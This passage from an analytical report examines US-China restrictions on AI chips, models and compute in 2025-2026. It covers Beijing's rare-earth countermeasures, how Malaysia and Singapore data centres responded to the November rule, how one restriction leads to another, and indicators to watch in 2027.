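| Public disclosure of Chinese models by companies | Under discussion |
| Entity List designation of DeepSeek and CXMT | Approved by a committee in 2025, then held back |
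| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened in July 2026 |
| Ban on private use | Not adopted |

Washington had therefore restricted only its own purchases, as governments often do for security reasons, and left private use alone. A ban on private use would be a much larger step, because it would cut one of the links that a partial policy has to preserve.

### How Beijing has responded

Beijing's strongest response so far came on 9 October 2025, ten days after the Commerce Department issued its rule on listed companies' subsidiaries. China announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking machines. Some foreign-made goods would have needed a Chinese licence if rare earths from China made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Washington had long claimed similar authority over foreign chips made with American technology. China also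 planned to review rare earth exports for the most advanced chips case by case.

Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. When he met Xi in South Korea at the end of October, the two governments agreed to suspend both sets of rules for a year. Beijing had probably prepared its controls well before September, but the American rule gave it an opportunity to use them. A dispute about subsidiaries nearly became a break in trade that would have hurt carmakers as well as chipmakers. Beijing also learned that pressure works, since Washington suspended a rule it had just issued.

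The next exchange was smaller. In June 2026 the Pentagon added companies including Alibaba and Baidu to its list of alleged Chinese military companies. Both rejected the label, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). On 22 June China barred exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (Global Times, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry calling this a response to the Pentagon's move. Most of the ten make military equipment or drones. Two, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are part of the American effort to depend less on China for rare earths. Beijing left out Nvidia and Microsoft, whose products Chinese companies want.

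Some of Beijing's precautions affect AI more directly. In mid-2026, its commerce ministry held talks about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. Such limits could end access that Washington has so far allowed. Beijing could not take back weights that people have already downloaded, but it could stop developers from publishing new ones. Chinese developers would then lose foreign users and the improvements those users make, which may be why the ministry consulted the companies first.

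Beijing has also tried to keep AI researchers and companies under its control. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would review the deal under its rules on technology exports and foreign investment. Chinese founders who hope to sell to an American buyer now have to consider Beijing's view, even after moving abroad.

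At first, Beijing responded to the November rule only with statements. The commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures "if the US persists" and asked for talks (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Neither ministry named a measure or a date. Beijing had also protested against the DeepSeek order in October, when the commerce ministry described it as a ban on products from "Chinese companies" in general (China Economic Net, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

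Two days after the warning, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and Beijing's official account of the meeting did not mention chip controls. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), another Reuters story, suggests that Beijing was patient because it already had leverage. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, and a former Chinese diplomat told Reuters that the Chinese had learned not to fulfil a promise "all at once".

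### Do Malaysia and Singapore have to choose a side?

Malaysia has the most to lose among the countries that host data centres for Chinese customers. It approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data-centre investment between 2021 and the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). In the first half of 2026, data centres and cloud services made up nearly 44 per cent of all approved investment.

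Malaysian data-centre stocks fell after the November rule. Shares in one supplier to the industry, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19 per cent the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). But the boom may already have been slowing. Malaysia approved 95.8 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first half of the year and 123.5 billion in the first nine months, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Approvals therefore fell from an average of 48 billion in each of the first two quarters to about 28 billion in the third. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because approvals vary a lot from quarter to quarter. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also reports that the industry already faced doubts about its financing and returns.

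The Malaysian government chose to cooperate. Its trade minister said on 18 November that operators should comply with the rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). After Washington put Megaspeed and six other organisations on the Entity List, the trade ministry said Malaysia's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator not to host, serve or lease space to them. Only two of the seven are listed at Malaysian addresses (Faisal, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, 2026).

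Operators could lose business by following the advice. One of the two Malaysian companies, Speedmatrix, reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). The advice also goes further than the November rule, which lets a Chinese customer rent a limited amount of compute without a licence.

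Singapore was already investigating Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Three of the seven listed organisations are in Singapore. Singapore's government can pursue a false customs declaration under its own law without endorsing American policy on China, which makes cooperation easier to defend at home.

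So far neither country has had to choose between the United States and China as a whole. Their data centres can still serve Chinese customers below the threshold, and Chinese companies can still invest in them. But they have much less choice over advanced chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system based on Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the remarks the next day. A government that needs Nvidia's next chips will be reluctant to announce such a project again.

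American policy could make that loyalty less rewarding. In November Trump announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centres abroad, though its details are still unsettled. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimated that American cloud companies could move about 36 per cent of their overseas capacity home, which would affect about a tenth of Malaysia's planned capacity, Xinhua reported. If the plan went ahead, Malaysia would lose American customers as well as the Chinese ones it had turned away at Washington's request, and an offer of Huawei chips would look more attractive. Washington would force governments to choose more openly if it told them they could not join both its AI coalition and China's.

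### How one restriction leads to another

Nvidia's sales to China show how one government's precautions can justify the other's. When Washington allowed H20 sales again, partly to keep Chinese developers dependent on US chips, Beijing had a reason to steer companies towards domestic ones. Opponents of chip sales can now cite Beijing's conduct as proof that China will never stay dependent. Each government has a reasonable case given what the other has done, so the two could move towards a full break without either wanting one.

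The same thing could happen with models. American critics of China fear that Beijing is using cheap open-weight models to make American companies dependent, much as Lutnick hoped to use chips to make Chinese developers dependent. If Beijing stopped publishing its best models, that would confirm the fear and strengthen the case for an American ban. Beijing would also have less to lose by withholding its models if Washington had already banned them.

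Each cut also gives American companies less reason to oppose the next one. Nvidia lobbied hard against chip controls when China brought in a large part of its revenue. Its forecast now excludes those sales, so a formal ban would barely change what investors expect. Microsoft would likewise have less reason to oppose further limits if it lost ByteDance's business. Opposition remains, however. The Business Times expected American technology executives to press for more leniency in China at the November meeting in Shenzhen (*AI chips, rare earths and trade*, 2026), and American companies that use Chinese models have a growing interest in keeping them legal.

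Trade talks have done the most to slow new restrictions. They led Washington to suspend the ownership rule and hold back more than 100 Entity List additions. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November and expected to meet again in Miami in December, which gave Washington a reason to postpone any measure that would spoil the summit.

But the same caution can let Chinese firms get around partial limits. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after American investigators asked for its records, but Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 17 months later. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. The delay became a scandal when Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and the administration issued a rule covering rented compute in every country. A steadier government might have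 acted against Megaspeed alone in 2025 and felt less need to look tough the next year.

Summits also postpone disputes more often than they settle them. The November rule still took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and the summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Congress is less interested in a truce than Trump is. During the week of the summit, a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status.

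### Signs to watch in 2027

The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Another extension would give both governments a reason to keep their harshest measures suspended. If the truce lapsed, the American ownership rule and China's wider rare-earth controls could both return. That would be a worse sign than any single new chip rule, because each measure would spread the dispute to thousands of companies that have nothing to do with AI.

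Existing services that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese firms need licences by 17 February. If BIS approves some applications with conditions, the limit is working as a partial one, but if it refuses them all, the threshold has become a fixed cap. BIS does not normally publish decisions on individual licences, so the first evidence may come from what Alibaba and Tencent tell their investors.

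The target of Beijing's promised countermeasures will matter more than their tone. Another short list of defence companies would fit the pattern of June 2026 and would not affect AI links. A ban on publishing the weights of leading models would close one of the few links that both countries still use heavily. A US disclosure rule for Chinese models would be compatible with a partial policy, but penalties for companies that use them would not.

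It would also be encouraging if Washington loosened a restriction without a crisis or a payment prompting it, for example by taking Malaysia off the list of risky destinations. H200 sales are a harder test because they can resume only if Washington keeps granting licences, Beijing lets the chips in and Nvidia decides the business is worthwhile.
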